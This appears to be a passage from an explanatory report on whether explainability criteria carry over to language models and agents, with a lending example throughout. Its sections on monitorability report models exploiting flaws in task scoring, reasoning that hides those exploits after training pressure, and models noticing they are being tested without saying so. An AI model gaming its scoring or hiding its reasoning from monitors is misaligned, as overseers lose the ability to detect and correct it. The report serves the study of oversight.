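No study of these tools has compared readers who received the recommended explanation with readers who received another one. Patel came closest to planning such a comparison, with a fifth task in which people judge the explanations, but had no access to Tesla's models and so could not generate the explanations. Even if completed, this task would show only whether people found the explanations adequate, not whether they understood them correctly.

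Members of the Dutch focus groups, who came from financial firms, regulators, universities and consultancies, were enthusiastic about van den Berg and colleagues' model, but they were judging whether it gave a good overview, not whether customers benefited. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study at the vehicle manufacturer Daimler Truck, is taking a similar approach. Practitioners first think aloud while applying existing techniques for defining a system's requirements. The researchers will then design a framework for explainability and discuss it with practitioners in focus groups. This could show whether professionals find the framework practical, but not whether it improves explanations for readers.

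The firms in the Dutch study did little to fill this gap. None of the 15 interviewees mentioned evaluating explanations, though both firms said they planned to address evaluation soon. Interviewees mentioned SHAP more than any other technique, but a machine-learning engineer at the lender thought it suited data scientists better than less technical colleagues. The lender's chief technology officer wanted to show SHAP values on a scale from 0 to 100, like a scorecard, so that people would take them more seriously. The scale might make the values easier to read, but it could also make people trust an unstable explanation more.

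An organisation can run the missing tests on a small scale. A lender could ask two teams to apply the same tool separately to its loan model and see whether they choose the same method. It could then recruit people similar to its applicants and randomly give each a letter based on either the method the tool recommends or the one the lender already uses. Each person would then say which changes would have led to approval. If the recommended method did not produce more correct answers, the lender would have little reason to switch for the applicants' sake.

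## Do the lists hold for language models and agents?

Researchers designed most of the lists for models that turn a table or an image into a score or a category. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, generates text and can write reasons for its own decisions. Those reasons are nearly always fluent, so they do well on comprehensibility whether or not they reflect how the model reached the decision.

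Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole application, including bank statements and a letter from the employer. The model refuses the loan and adds that the applicant's short time in the job makes repayment uncertain. Anyone can understand this explanation, but there is no formula to check it against. Many such models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Because the answer builds on this text, the text is a better candidate for a faithful explanation than reasons the model adds afterwards. But it can still omit or misstate the factors that led to the decision.

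### Testing the reasons a model gives

Researchers test a model's stated reasons by changing an input that should matter and checking whether the reasons mention it. The lender could add a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, then run the model 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If refusals rise from 30 to 80, the note accounts for about 50 of them, so about 50 explanations should mention it. If only five do, most of those explanations omit a cause of the refusal. The lender needs many runs because the model's answers also vary by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released test sets from OpenAI and a method for filtering out cases in which chance variation dominates.

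Most of these tests plant one known cue, so they cannot find causes that nobody thought of. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites an approach that needs no planted cue, in which researchers ask a model whether X is greater than Y and then whether Y is greater than X. If the model answers yes to both, its reasoning must be wrong at least once. In the paper's own experiments, some reasoning gave no false cause but left out an important part of the decision, which is another reason to rate completeness separately from faithfulness.

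*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that results also depend on where and how the cue reaches the model, so one percentage cannot describe a model's faithfulness in general. The paper also cites the counterargument that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. If the manager's note only led the model to recheck a debt that really was too high, an explanation that names only the debt is incomplete but not false.

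*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models reason when they should faithfully represent a document that conflicts with their training. In 65.1% of cases, Claude Sonnet reasoned that the document was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the document without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases. These are older models, but a loan officer could face either failure when a model reports what an employer's letter says. The paper describes Claude's pattern as more dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible. However, a reviewer who also has the original instruction can at least see the departure in Claude's reasoning, which is harder when GPT-4o doesn't mention it.

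### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Developers often measure something narrower than faithfulness, called monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect particular behaviour, such as cheating on a task. OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* uses this score:

Monitorability = share of bad cases detected × share of good cases cleared

A reader who detects 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one who flags everything scores zero. The score depends on the reader as well as the text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which can fail if the monitor is weak, even when the reasoning is informative.

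The newest models do worse on this. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which found that the model's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

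OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied two abilities that could make a model's reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first improves with some changes to the model's architecture and when the base model, the product of the first stage of training, gets better at predicting text. The second can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and with training on text from other models. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can leave out a reason does not always do so, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by the blogger draganover,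 reaches a similar conclusion about base models and calls for all leading developers to publish these figures.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes exploited flaws in how its task was scored, and the share of these exploits that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions stayed roughly constant. A lender that rewarded its model for acceptable-sounding reasons might therefore get a model that writes down fewer unacceptable reasons but still acts on just as many.

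The trend may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output. This improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training. But reasoning can predict an output without giving its cause. For example, "This application will fail" predicts a refusal but would not help the applicant understand it.

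A lender may not see the model's original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives its customers only summaries, while Anthropic provides the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings. Summarizing is another step at which information can be lost. Regulators may learn more than customers because, under the EU's code of practice, reports on monitorability are filed with the AI Office (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

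### Translating internal activity into text

If written reasoning reveals less, developers can examine the numbers inside the model instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe these numbers in words and another to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the model's internal state.

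During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning it. The researchers had to confirm such findings with other methods because the training explicitly rewards descriptions only for allowing the reconstruction, not for being faithful or easy to interpret.

According to Lindsey, improving, evaluating and deploying monitoring that reads a model's internal activity directly is more urgent because of the concern that written reasoning will reveal less. *Would this change your answer?* found no benefit from interpretability tools when it tested them on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. For now, a description of a model's internal activity could give a lender's developers ideas for what to test, but it would be weak grounds for a refusal letter. A lender that rents its model from another company also usually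 cannot see that activity.

### Which step caused the decision?

An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often by searching documents and using other programs. A faithful explanation of one step may not show which step decided the outcome. To find that step, Mahale proposes redoing a single step and measuring how the outcome changes.

Mahale's legal case is credit scoring, and the test case is an artificial chain of four steps. In loan terms, the agent fetches a letter template, searches for payment problems, records the time and makes a recommendation. The template and the time have no effect. The search finds a problem half the time, and the recommendation follows the search result in 90% of runs. The outcome is the average of the search result and the recommendation, where 1 means refusal. In the run under dispute, the search found a problem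 and the recommendation followed it, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the average change in the outcome after redoing each step:

| Step redone | Later steps use new random draws | Later steps keep the original draws |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the template | −0.50 | 0 |
| Search for payment problems | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Record the time | −0.05 | 0 |
| Make the recommendation | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Redoing the template with new random draws also restarts the search, which then finds no problem half the time. This makes the template seem as important as the search. Keeping the original draws removes this error, but a zero still does not prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the recommendation contradicts the search result. In those runs, the search affects the outcome in two opposite ways that cancel out, so it also gets a zero.

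This method works only if the provider recorded enough to replay the decision. Mahale defines four cumulative levels of records:

| Level | What someone can do with the records | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitor the system as a whole | Documentation and logs in whatever detail the provider chooses |
| L1 | Put the steps of one decision in order | Each step's type, input and output, and the rule that produced the final decision |
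| L2 | Redo one step and keep the rest the same | Random draws, the probabilities of possible outputs, software versions, outside data, and which tools are safe to rerun |
| L3 | Defend the attribution against a challenge | Longer storage, links between different companies' records, and a count of cases the method could not handle |

The AI Act requires only L0. It prescribes no minimum log content for credit scoring, and it generally requires documentation to be kept for ten years but logs for only six months. An applicant who complains after a year might get a description of the system but no log of the refusal. Article 86 would not help, since Mahale accepts that it does not require attributing the decision to steps.

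L1 requires the final decision to come from a recorded rule that does not itself call a language model, which would affect how lenders build agents. A lender could let the model collect facts for a fixed scoring rule, but the model that wrote the refusal in the opening example would not qualify. The proposal is untested. Mahale planned an experiment on a live system but had none available, and no provider has yet tried to keep these records.

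### Evidence that a reader can open

A language model's explanation often makes claims about documents, for example that the employer described the applicant's contract as temporary. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes judging such output by the evidence behind each claim. In this example, "claim support" means that the employer's letter does describe the contract as temporary. "Evidence visibility" means that a reviewer can find and open the letter, and "evidence recoverability" means that the same version is still available later. Two further properties require the system to use only documents it is permitted to use and to present its output as advice where a person has to decide.

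Different readers need different properties. Auditors need visible and recoverable evidence to reconstruct what happened, while loan officers mainly need to know whether the evidence supports the claim. Applicants need to see the evidence and know whether it supports the claim, and they should get the same result when they check the record again.

A document can support an output without being the reason for it, because the model may have written the claim from memory and added a fitting citation afterwards. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a 2025 study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. To test for this problem, Ozturk and Aydiner changed a value in the source document. The answer changed to match in all five cases, but the test was very small and they did not complete the rest of the planned procedure.

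Their other results are mixed:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Assign a question to one of 15 subject areas | Right in 137 of 150 cases |
| Answer from a source built into the model's weights | Right in 0 of 15 cases |
| Distinguish claims that a source contradicts from claims it does not cover | AUC of 0.008, with a target of at least 0.65 |
| Keep the passage with the answer in the text sent to the model | Lost in 118 of 221 cases, and in none after a repair |

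AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. A value of 0.008 means that the scores almost always ranked the two groups in the wrong order, probably because a contradicted claim shares many words with the passage that contradicts it. A simple program could therefore give a high support score to a letter that wrongly calls a permanent contract temporary. The lost passages are also a problem because a log might list a document as retrieved even though the relevant part never reached the model.

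Ozturk and Aydiner work for the organisation that develops the system and deserve credit for publishing these failures. But they have not yet run their planned tests of whether people find the claims supported and whether the evidence can be restored later. The properties they list are useful requirements, but no system has yet been shown to meet them.

### Explanations adapted to each reader

A language model can also explain another model's decision. Meske and colleagues want such explanations to answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the algorithm decide?", and to adapt to each reader. The nurses in their fieldwork had different qualifications and language backgrounds, so one fixed text would not have suited them all. A refused applicant who struggles with the standard letter could ask for simpler words, and an accountant could ask for the calculation. The explanation would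 then fit the individual reader, a property that Krutský and colleagues dropped from their list.

The model may add content of its own. Given the attribution of −6 for years in the job, it might write that people who change jobs tend to miss payments. The loan formula contains no such finding, though the claim sounds reasonable. Meske and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ask who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect explanation informs an important decision. They illustrate their design with mock-ups, which cannot settle either point.

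The lender can test the language model that writes the letter in the same way as a model that explains itself. If the lender swaps the attributions for job tenure and debt and the letter still gives job tenure as the reason, the text comes from general knowledge about lending. The lender could also have a program calculate every figure and use the language model only for wording. Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for decision subjects and, for developers, methods that trace a language model's internal workings, so the lender should also give the language model different material for each reader.

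### The six properties, one by one

| Property | Does it carry over? | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | With a new test | Change an input and check the stated reasons, or redo a step of an agent's work |
| Stability | With a new test | Compare the reasons across runs, since the wording can change without the meaning |
| Comprehensibility | Yes | Test what readers can work out, because fluent text makes ratings less informative |
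| Verifiability | Only in part | Add the source of each claim and a record that readers can recover |
| Actionability | Yes | Run the proposed change many times, because one approval may be chance |
| Scalability | Yes | Count the cost of storing records and replaying steps |

Stability needs particular care because language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at settings that should make the outputs identical. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt at the least random setting produced 80 different texts. After a change to the software that ran the model, all 1,000 texts were identical. A lender that cannot control this software should keep a copy of each explanation it sends, since it may be unable to generate the same one again.

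The largest gap is in verifiability. A loan officer's expertise is enough to check a claim such as "more debt makes repayment less likely", but the officer has to read the employer's letter to find out whether a model has misread this applicant's contract.
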